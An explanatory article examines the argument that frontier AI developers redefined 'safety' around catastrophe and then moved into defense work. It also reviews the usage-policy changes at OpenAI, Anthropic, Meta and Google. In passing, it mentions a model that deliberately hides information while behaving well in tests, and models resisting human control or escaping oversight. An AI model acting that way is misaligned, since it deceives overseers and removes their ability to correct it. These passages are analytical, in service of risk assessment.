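# Did frontier AI developers use "safety" to enter defense work? The safety co-option argument

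## What does the safety co-option argument claim?

The safety co-option argument is a criticism of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Its proponents claim that these companies redefined AI "safety" as the prevention of catastrophe and gained standing with national-security agencies by warning of catastrophe. They claim that the companies then took up defense work, and that militaries came to expect less proof before relying on an AI system.

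The fullest statement of the argument is Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social consequences of AI and often criticizes the large technology companies. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, is a safety engineer whose institute profile lists safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. From late 2020 to mid-2021 she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, the company's coding tool. Her profile calls the framework she built there "a de facto methodology used across AI labs". If her institute's description is right, she is criticizing a practice she helped to start. Myers West co-directs the institute and, according to her profile there, was a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade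 Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator.

Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on the military's own interests. They accept that armies want weapons that destroy the right targets, and they object that poorly tested AI will do this badly. They argue that the United States, in hurrying to stay ahead of China, may discard the practices that made its equipment dependable and so lose the advantage it wanted to protect. This is presumably what they mean by the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle.

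### The basic terms

Most of the paper's vocabulary comes from system safety, the engineering discipline of keeping a specific system from causing unacceptable harm in a specific use. Khlaaf told PBS that she comes from this tradition, and gave airplanes and nuclear plants as examples of what it covers.

Khlaaf and Myers West say Israeli forces in Gaza have used a language model to translate intercepted phone calls so that analysts could choose targets from them. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In a system like this, it might be a tendency to confuse two similar Arabic words, which could put the wrong man on a target list. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the system for this use. How much confidence is enough depends on the risk threshold, which is the level of risk above which somebody must act and below which they may accept the risk.

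Engineers often express the threshold for acceptable risk as a number. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose work Khlaaf and Myers West treat as the model, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Other engineers use safety integrity levels, which grade a protective function by how often it may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail between 1 and 10 times in 100, and at the highest between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. Khlaaf and Myers West first object that no public body has settled what level of risk society will tolerate from AI. Starr also held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers are now both measuring the risk and deciding how much is acceptable.

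A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the translation model, it would have to cover the dialect, the recording quality and what an analyst does with a doubtful sentence. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, including its safety requirements. Validation checks that it does its intended job in the field without unacceptable risk. A good score on a general language exam would not establish either. Khlaaf and Myers West draw a comparison with aviation, where the regulator certifies a particular aircraft design and has no standard test for vehicles in general.

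AI companies use capability evaluations to test what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, apart from any particular deployment. Their usage policies set rules for what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

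### The five claims

People who make the argument tend to run its parts together. Pulled apart, it contains five claims:

1. The meaning of "safety" in AI shifted, from keeping a particular system from doing harm to preventing catastrophes that powerful models might cause.
2. Warnings of catastrophe gave developers standing with security agencies.
3. Developers turned to defense work, which some of them had earlier ruled out.
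4. The proof that militaries expect of an AI system fell.
5. The new meaning of "safety" and the warnings of catastrophe helped cause the turn to defense work and the fall in proof.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, developers may have turned to defense work (claim 3) simply for the money, in which case claim 5 would be wrong.

### Which claims the paper makes

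Khlaaf and Myers West spend most of their paper on the change of meaning (claim 1) and the fall in proof (claim 4). They argue that AI researchers took over established terms such as "safety case" and dropped the requirements that gave them force, which they call "safety revisionism". Their main American example of the fall in proof is Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. They say it relied on capability evaluations and ended by handing over to a new unit devoted to rapid experimentation. Their most detailed examples of badly tested systems come from the Israeli military in Gaza. Those examples are relevant to whether armies field undertested AI, but they do little to show that an AI company's talk of catastrophe contributed to it.

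The paper makes the claim about standing (claim 2) in outline. The authors write that technologists used a supposed arms race with China, along with speculative "existential" risks, to take over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They cite four newspaper and magazine pieces in support, including an op-ed co-written by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Opinion pieces can show what industry leaders asked for, but not that any official listened. Treating the arms race and existential risk as one rationale is also a problem, because someone who fears that AI will kill everyone may for that reason want nobody to race, while someone eager to beat China may think the talk of extinction is silly.

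The authors barely discuss the turn to defense work (claim 3). OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, appears only as one of seven references for a single sentence, and the authors never mention the bans on military use that developers reversed. The omission is a little odd, since both had criticized OpenAI for dropping its ban. Khlaaf told The Intercept in January 2024 that the new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety, and Myers West called its language vague.

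Other people connected the defense deals to the rest of the argument. In 2025 the host of *Decoder*, a podcast from The Verge, introduced an interview with Khlaaf by listing OpenAI's dropped ban, the partnerships with Anduril and Palantir, and the Defense Department contracts, and contrasted these with the companies' reputation for safety. The AI Now Institute reposted the introduction. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made the same connection and treated the reversed bans as a measure of how far the industry had strayed from its earlier commitments. The five-part argument therefore combines claims from several sources, and a weakness in claim 3 would not count against the 2025 paper.

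On causation (claim 5), Khlaaf and Myers West argue mainly that changed words lead to weaker proof. In rough outline, they say that no legislature or regulator has settled how much risk from AI is too much, and that military programs invite AI developers to help design the evaluations. The developers propose tests of general capability and describe the results in terms that defense officials already trust. An official responsible for managing the risk, who may not know that the terms have changed, then approves a system with only "a veneer of safety".

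They also describe an almost opposite kind of damage. Once "safety" suggests speculation about superhuman machines, politicians can dismiss it. Their example is a February 2025 speech in which Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and, in the next sentence, called for reliable power plants, although making power plants reliable is exactly what safety engineers work on. Some officials could trust the word too much while others have stopped respecting it, but each claim needs its own evidence.

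### Intent or effect

The argument has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, developers deliberately promoted a convenient meaning of "safety" to win government business or escape scrutiny. In the weak version, their actions had that effect, whether or not they intended it.

Khlaaf and Myers West do not settle whether the weakening of safety principles is deliberate. Their introduction refers to weakening them "purposely or inadvertently", but they later write that technologists "have sought to substitute" their own frameworks for traditional ones, which suggests intent. Khlaaf has been blunter in the press. In comments that the AI Now Institute reposted, she called the companies' appeal to the national interest "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding". The producers of Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series on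 which she appeared, likewise say that AI safety experts are eroding the older field "to rush" poor technology into militaries.

She continued this criticism in September 2026, telling The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts emphasize "self-beneficial skewed risks". In a WIRED article that November, according to the AI Now Institute, she contrasted unsubstantiated claims about extinction with the established field of risk assessment.

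The strong version needs evidence about what people were thinking: internal messages, planning documents, testimony from former staff, or conduct that is hard to explain innocently. Profiting from a belief does not show that a company holds it insincerely. Khlaaf and Myers West also direct their accusation at "AI technologists", a group that includes AI safety organizations as well as commercial labs. The motive of winning contracts cannot explain the behavior of a safety organization that sells nothing to the Pentagon, so the strong version would have to identify a different motive.

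The weak version doesn't depend on developers' motives, but it still requires evidence that the standard of proof would have stayed higher if developers had talked about safety differently, which is also hard to show.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the change of meaning (claim 1) is a document in which a developer uses an established safety term without the requirements that engineers attach to it. Evidence that AI researchers openly presented their usage as new, or that engineers had long used the term loosely, would count against the claim. The evidence so far is mixed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)*, a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, reports that researchers justified borrowing the method by pointing to its use in nuclear power and aviation, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind then brought it into their own safety frameworks. The borrowing therefore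 drew on the older industries' authority. But the researchers also wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what a safety case for frontier AI would look like, which suggests they were not trying to pass off a new method as an old one.

Procurement records are the best place to test claim 2. The claim is stronger if officials gave developers' knowledge of catastrophic risk as a reason for consulting or hiring them, and weaker if officials cared only about performance and price. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, credit frontier labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" that could help the department avoid surprise. This gives the claim some support, because it shows that the department valued the labs' views on risk, or at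 least that its contract writers were willing to say so. But the wording praises frontier labs as a class, so it does not show that the companies that warned most loudly gained the most.

The same agreements provide most of the evidence needed to establish claim 3. Dated policies and contracts can resolve what remains uncertain, and the claim would need correcting only for a developer that had been doing comparable defense work all along.

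The fall in proof (claim 4) is harder to establish than it looks, because it could mean either that the written requirement became weaker or that officials stopped enforcing an unchanged one. Waived rules, smaller testing offices and systems in service without completed tests would support the claim. Records showing that AI models had passed the same checks as other military systems would count against it. Outsiders may see neither kind of evidence because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, developers keep corporate secrets and the military classifies how it uses the systems. A missing test report could mean that nobody ran the test or that the report is secret.

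Public evidence does suggest a decline. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found in 2026 that the Pentagon had "sharply curtailed" its efforts to test major weapons systems and to assess the risk of civilian harm. This supports claim 4 but complicates claim 5, because the Pentagon itself made the cuts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordering faster but riskier ways of buying new technology, following President Trump's executive orders to speed up AI adoption. If those orders would have come anyway, developers' use of the word "safety" explains little. Claim 5 would need more direct evidence, such as an official accepting a capability evaluation in place of the usual tests, or citing a developer's warnings as a reason to skip them.

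A developer that publicly asked for more proof would count against claim 5, especially its strong version. Amodei did something like this in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it set on military use. In remarks replayed on WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), he said that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough to make fully autonomous weapons". Khlaaf and Myers West want people to argue in this way about whether a system is fit for a particular use. His remark is evidence against the view that developers set out to lower the bar everywhere. It counts less against the weak version, since a company can refuse one use and still have made other uses easier to approve.

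## How did the meaning of "AI safety" change?

Engineers had a settled definition of safety long before anyone applied the word to language models. Khlaaf and Myers West use the one in an international standards guide, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". That definition leaves open how large a risk is and who decides whether it is tolerable. Starr worked on both questions, and his answers are the standard that Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers fail to meet.

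### Starr's risk analysis

Starr worked on the Manhattan Project, then on commercial nuclear power, and by 1980 was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body. In Khlaaf and Myers West's account, he wanted analysts to trace how accidents happen, estimate how likely and how bad they are, and find ways to reduce the risk. He thought the public should decide what risks to accept, and saw experts making that decision for them as a mark of an autocratic society.

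Starr also saw that people count harm in two ways. On the societal view, twice as many deaths are roughly twice as bad. In a 1980 article reprinted in the seminar volume *Risk* (Kunreuther 1982), Starr and Chris Whipple thought this might usually be a fair assumption for a whole population. But nobody treats their own death this way. As it becomes more likely, the harm they see in it rises without limit. Khlaaf and Myers West give a milder example from Starr, in which the individual view counts one person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. They report that he thought autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal view, while democracies use both. An army that accepts a few wrong targets in exchange for faster operations is taking the societal view, rather than the individual view of the people it hits by mistake.

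In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) paired his upper bound of one death a year per 10,000 people (10⁻⁴) with a much lower design target. He compared the upper bound to the ordinary risks of living. Engineers could only estimate a plant's risk by calculation, so he wanted them to aim far below the bound in case their calculations were wrong.

Starr's abstract gives the design target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. In a city of a million people, that is the difference between one death a century and one a decade. He adds that the target is about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, but the abstract doesn't give that risk, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is right. Khlaaf and Myers West copied the mismatch into a footnote, and it also appears in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation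 of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument doesn't depend on the number, but the error is a little awkward because their paper criticizes others for vague thresholds.

Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, an operator that has met a risk limit must keep reducing risk until further reductions are no longer worth their cost. American nuclear regulators used a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", and tried to set a dollar figure for it. According to the NRC's history, the commission proposed in 1982 to use $1,000 per person-rem as its yardstick for whether a safety improvement was worth its cost. (A person-rem measures radiation dose added up over everyone exposed.) The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had suggested $100. At that figure, the industry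 would have stopped spending on safety much sooner, which illustrates why Khlaaf and Myers West don't want AI developers to choose their own stopping point.

The same history only partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. In 1954 Congress required reactors to provide "adequate protection" without defining it, and according to the NRC's history, regulators went on to approve plants without directly asking "how safe is safe enough?" The commission wrote its safety goals only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, though it did then hold workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, and ask for public comment. In 1983 it adopted trial goals, including one that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. It adopted the final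 version in 1986.

Starr is an imperfect example of the division of labor named after him, because he was an industry technologist proposing how much risk the public should accept. According to the NRC's history, his proposal relied heavily on plant owners' financial interest in avoiding accidents, with the regulator checking on them and requiring protections that help the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* that every rule for evaluating risk contains value judgments. If so, experts can't give society a neutral number, because someone has already decided which harms to count.

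At a comparable stage, nuclear power was still decades away from an agreed threshold, so it is not unusual that AI lacks one. The more important difference is that a reactor needed a license from a public body even before the threshold was settled, while American law requires no comparable license for a frontier model.

### From accidents to catastrophe

Early work on modern AI safety was fairly close to the engineering sense. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Safety engineers would have recognized the subject, although the paper lacked the hazard analysis they might have expected. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its designers had rewarded it only for cleaning. Amodei and his colleagues wrote that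 people could discuss such accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios.

Researchers also used "safety" for alignment, which means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train language models to follow instructions better, and described the results as better aligned. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this usage confuses safety with intent. A system can do exactly what its operator wants and still hurt people if the operator's plan is dangerous or the surroundings differ from what the designers expected.

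By 2023 catastrophe had become central to AI safety. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed rules for models whose capabilities might threaten public safety. Khlaaf and Myers West quote its phrase about a "model's capabilities from proliferating broadly" to illustrate what AI researchers now mean by safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the phrase to describe one of the difficulties regulators face, not to define safety.

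The developers then wrote this concern into company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company named capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promised to test for them and add safeguards once a model had them. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", a name adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

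The companies have since revised these policies, and the later versions still concentrate on catastrophe:

- OpenAI's April 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It also defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist human control.
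- Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite introduced safety roadmaps and risk reports. It also dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's definition partly addresses Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that developers never say what "catastrophe" means. It specifies a scale of harm, "thousands of deaths", but an engineering risk threshold must also specify how likely an event of that scale is allowed to be. Anthropic's change arguably moves away from the engineering sense of safety, in which crossing a risk threshold is supposed to trigger action. The pledge to pause had at least stated clearly what that action would be.

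The older meaning remained in use. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, covered ordinary unreliability and bias as well as loss of control.

### One model, two descriptions

Suppose an intelligence unit uses a language model to summarize intercepted messages, and analysts decide from the summaries whom to investigate or target.

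A safety engineer would start by asking how this particular use could hurt someone. The model might drop a "not", so that a refusal to join an attack reads as an agreement. It might confuse two men with the same name. It might do worse in one dialect than in another, or present a doubtful transcription as certain. Then the engineer would ask how often these errors happen and what catches them. If the unit processes 10,000 messages a day and one summary in 1,000 points to the wrong person, that is ten dangerous summaries a day. If analysts catch nine, one still gets through. Someone with the authority must decide whether that is tolerable. Even if it is, ALARP would probably require an easy extra precaution, such as making analysts read the original message before they act on a name.

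Tired human interpreters make mistakes too, but Khlaaf and Myers West refuse to use average human performance as the threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. They have a point. Ten interpreters will probably make different mistakes, while one model may misread the same idiom in every message. They also warn that errors build up when one system's output feeds another. But a commander choosing between the model and the interpreters still needs to compare their performance, even if the comparison can't settle whether either is safe enough.

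A developer applying a catastrophic-capability threshold would instead ask whether the same model could help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, or speed up AI research enough to escape human oversight. The model could fall well below every such threshold and still put the wrong person on a list.

| Failure | Hazard analysis of the summarizer | Catastrophic-capability threshold |
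|---|---|---|
| A summary drops a "not" | Covers it | Misses it |
| Analysts stop checking the originals | Covers it, if the analysis includes the people | Misses it |
| A thief copies the model and uses it to attack a power grid | Probably misses it, as a different use | Covers it |
| Another customer gets help making a pathogen | Misses it | Covers it |
| The model deliberately hides information | Covers the omission, but may miss a model that behaves well in tests | May detect the tendency, but not its effect on this task |

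A more capable model can do better on one of the two assessments and worse on the other. For example, it may write better summaries but also come closer to being useful for a cyberattack.

### "Safety case" and "red-teaming"

Khlaaf and Myers West's most detailed complaint about "safety case" is that the order of the work has been reversed. Traditionally, society or a regulator sets a threshold, engineers turn it into a claim about a particular system, and the safety case shows whether the evidence supports the claim. Google DeepMind's framework instead described a "robustness target" based on a safety case, so the argument that was supposed to show that a system met the target became a way of choosing it. If the same company builds the system, picks the target and writes the case, it both measures the risk and decides whether to accept it, two tasks that Starr separated.

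Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the framework treats a safety case as a mitigation, when writing one is how engineers discover what they need to mitigate. Engineers have established methods for this. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from each part and ask what happens if it fails. Khlaaf and Myers West answer the complaint that safety case writers look only for favorable evidence by saying that engineers already use "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false.

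The paper's criticism of the order of work is right about the wording it quotes, but that wording comes from the 2024 framework. In February 2025, two months before the paper, Google DeepMind described a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks had fallen to an acceptable level, which is much closer to the engineering definition. But a corporate body at the company still reviewed the case, so the company decided what was acceptable.

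Khlaaf and Myers West's other example is weaker because Anthropic used the term "affirmative case", so it can hardly have corrupted the term "safety case". Their objection still applies in substance, since a claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" gives an assessor no number to test. They accept that people may use the same style of argument for other purposes if they call it an "assurance case", so developers could resolve part of the dispute by changing the label.

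The meaning of "red-teaming" changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce something harmful, then using the results to improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say the closest engineering equivalent is boundary or stress testing, which looks for failures at the edges of what a system should handle. For the message summarizer, that would mean testing it on garbled recordings, double negatives and mixed dialects. The intelligence unit would learn almost nothing about how the model handles these by getting it to explain how to build a bomb.

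Computer security borrowed the term "red-teaming" from war games in which a red team played the enemy, so pointing out that the term was borrowed again is a weak criticism. It matters more whether anyone treats red-teaming results as proof that a system is fit for use. There is some evidence of people trying to prevent this. In November 2024, officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued for treating AI red-teaming as one part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV).

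### Replacement, addition or confusion?

The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West comes partly from safety engineers whose work they cite. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (December 2024), John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli call the traditional assessment of a system in its context "downstream" safety and work on a general model's dangerous abilities "upstream" safety, and they look for ways each could help the other. Khlaaf and Myers West agree that applying systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can be constructive. They correctly deny that the result is an assessment of safety in a particular use, but an upstream researcher could accept that too.

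Catastrophic-risk work also covers harms that the older goals left out. According to the NRC's history, the 1983 nuclear safety goals excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the commission had no basis for measuring those risks. Frontier developers worry about similar things, such as terrorists misusing a model or spies stealing it. Khlaaf and Myers West can answer that nuclear officials dealt with these dangers without calling them safety hazards, and that misuse of a new technology is an old problem. That is a reasonable argument for giving the work a different name, but it does little to show that the work is pointless.

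Risk analysis has also included concern about extreme events. In the article that Kunreuther reprinted, Starr and Whipple quote an earlier writer who compared two ways that 4 billion people could die in accidents over 2,000 years. Small accidents at the time killed about 2 million people a year, which adds up to that total, and the world carried on. A single accident that killed 4 billion people, then the entire world population, would be unacceptable even once in 2,000 years, because nobody would be left to recover. This is very close to the reasoning of people who now prioritize extinction risk from AI, though it does not show that the risk is large.

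Some of the borrowing was open, too. In March 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, defined the term for its own purpose, as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The definition plainly leaves out most of what could go wrong with the message summarizer, but a procurement officer who sees only the words "safety case" in a sales document cannot tell that.

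Based on this record, the catastrophic sense of "safety" was mainly an addition to the older meaning. It is fair to call some of the borrowed terms confusing, especially "safety case" as Google DeepMind first used it. The most serious claim in "safety revisionism" is that the new meaning replaced the older one. The developers' own documents cannot establish that, because they don't show which checks a military buyer skipped.

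## What did the developers' bans on military use say, and how were they withdrawn?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all relaxed their public rules on military or intelligence use of AI. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use but kept a narrower one on weapons. Anthropic, which had never banned military use in general, exempted selected government agencies from some of its other rules. Meta kept its ban for most users but exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors. Google deleted a pledge not to build certain kinds of AI.

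The common claim that developers reversed their bans in 2024 is true of OpenAI, partly true of Meta, misleading about Anthropic, and wrong about the year for Google.

### OpenAI: a ban dropped

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the replacement, The Intercept reported, OpenAI told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI removed the phrase "military and warfare" without announcing the change.

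The new rule bans certain acts instead of a type of customer, so an army clerk who used ChatGPT to process purchase orders was arguably breaking the old rule but is not breaking the new one. The weapons example became stricter in one respect, because it now covers using weapons as well as developing them. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, told The Intercept that the ban on using the technology to injure people or destroy property also applied to militaries. Read literally, that rules out much of what armies do, but he declined to say whether it ruled out all military use.

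The hard cases are tasks that contribute to violence indirectly, such as the message summarizer. The old policy plainly barred an army from using it to pick targets. Under the new one, it is debatable whether writing the summary counts as helping to injure people. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as the work didn't involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command system that directs it.

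OpenAI may never have enforced the old ban strictly. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce it, and some of the custom chatbots on its platform suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Removing the ban may therefore have had little immediate effect. But until January 10, a large Pentagon contract would have been hard to reconcile with the published ban on "military and warfare". The following week, Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up a lucrative defense market.

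OpenAI wrote in its changelog that the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. Felix first told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that ordinary users could remember, now that they could build their own chatbots. He later added by email that the company wanted to pursue some national-security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Army Technology, OpenAI was already doing this work, and the company's spokesperson said it "was not clear" whether the old ban on military use allowed it.

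The doubt about DARPA was reasonable, since securing open-source software is not obviously warfare, even if a military agency asks for it. But OpenAI could have settled it by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and instead it removed the whole "military and warfare" category. A wish for clarity doesn't explain that very well, because the phrase was one of the clearer ones in the policy.

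### Anthropic: exceptions granted

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited people from using the company's models to design, market, help distribute or use weapons. It also barred businesses from "battlefield management applications", which it listed with facial recognition and predictive policing as ways of covertly tracking people. It had no rule against military customers, so an army could presumably have used Claude, Anthropic's model, to plan its food deliveries.

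By June 2024, the weapons clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) no longer included the word "utilize". It covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons, but not using them. Anthropic had described its revisions in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which gave clarity as the goal and did not mention this change or military use. The omission may have been a drafting accident. The same policy still prohibited facilitating violence against people, and Anthropic wrote around the same time that its restrictions on the "design or use of weapons" remained in force. The narrower wording probably did not change how Anthropic applied the ban.

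The more important change came in mid-2024, when Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected" government agencies in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The company was also putting two of its models on Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. The exceptions allowed the selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained.

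Anthropic's examples are all protective, but the category also includes other uses. An agency that reads foreign messages to warn of an attack can also use them to locate the people planning it. Only the remaining rules on weapons and violence would then restrict the use of intelligence analysis for targeting, and an agency and Anthropic could disagree about when those rules apply.

Anthropic also allowed for exceptions in the policy itself. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Two archived versions of the policy have the same effective date, June 6, but only one includes this clause. Anthropic presumably added it later without changing the date, which would make it hard for a customer or critic to know when the rule had changed.

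Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated March 16, added domestic surveillance to the list of uses that remained forbidden. It also listed what Anthropic considers when choosing eligible agencies: whether its models suit the proposed use, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, what the law authorizes the agency to do, how much independent oversight the agency has, and whether the agency will keep talking to the company. Asking whether a model suits a particular use is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, although Anthropic makes the judgment itself.

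### Meta: an exception for the United States

Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, prohibited "military" and "warfare" uses and espionage. In November 2024 the company announced that it was making Llama available to American defense and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The terms still prohibited these uses for everyone else. The change took the same form as Anthropic's but was much broader, because it allowed defense work as well as intelligence analysis.

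Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the exemption by arguing that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an older version of Llama. Meta called that use unauthorized, but a company can do little to stop someone who has already downloaded its model. The ban had therefore mainly restrained users inclined to obey it, which for Meta meant the US government and its contractors. Meta had a fair practical case for the exemption, although the same facts also support the view that it should have thought harder about releasing the models at all.

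### Google: a pledge deleted

Google's 2018 *AI Principles* limited the company's own conduct. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", they ruled out designing or deploying weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. For technologies likely to cause harm in general, Google could proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but the weapons item had no such exception.

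CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google made the pledge days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. CBS News also noted that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles. He did not promise to stay out of military work, either. SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* quotes him as saying that Google would continue working with "governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity.

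The words "principal purpose" also limited the pledge. Injury is not the principal purpose of a general chatbot, so Google could arguably have sold one to an army without breaking the pledge. Google said in 2018 that it would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. The pledge restricted custom weapons software more firmly than it restricted the kind of model the Pentagon later bought.

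Google removed both exclusions on February 4, 2025. In its new section on "responsible development and deployment", Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). International law permits many weapons and many kinds of surveillance, so a lawful targeting system that the old text excluded could meet the new standard.

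In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune (2025) reported that the post never mentioned the old promises. In *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions*, Senator Markey complained that the closest it came was "vague language" about pursuing AI responsibly.

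Fortune also noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That makes a political motive plausible, but Google had been rebuilding ties with the Pentagon for years. Markey's letter cites a 2021 WIRED article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon" (Project Maven was the drone-footage program). The deletion looks more like a late update to reflect that shift than the start of Google's return to defense work.

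### Did anyone cite catastrophic risk?

If developers had used fear of catastrophe to justify working for the military, these announcements would have been a natural place to do it. The table compares the reasons the developers gave.

| Change | Clearer wording | Needs of government users | Advantage for democracies | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Yes | Yes, in a later statement | No | No |
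| Anthropic, mid-2024 | No | Yes | Hinted at | As a limit on the exception |
| Meta, November 2024 | No | Partly | Yes, over China | No |
| Google, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the four developers said it was allowing military or intelligence use of its technology to prevent a catastrophe. Journalists sometimes mentioned the two subjects together. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools for national security*, noted that OpenAI had set up a team on "catastrophic risks" three months before it changed its policy. The timing is correct, but OpenAI's statement to him was about DARPA and did not link the policy change to catastrophic risks.

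Anthropic came closest when it announced its exceptions. It wrote that working with governments was essential to a safe transition to "transformative AI", and mentioned that the British AI Safety Institute had tested one of its models before release. A reader could easily conclude that selling to intelligence agencies and submitting to safety tests were parts of one project. This gives some support to the weak version of the co-option argument.

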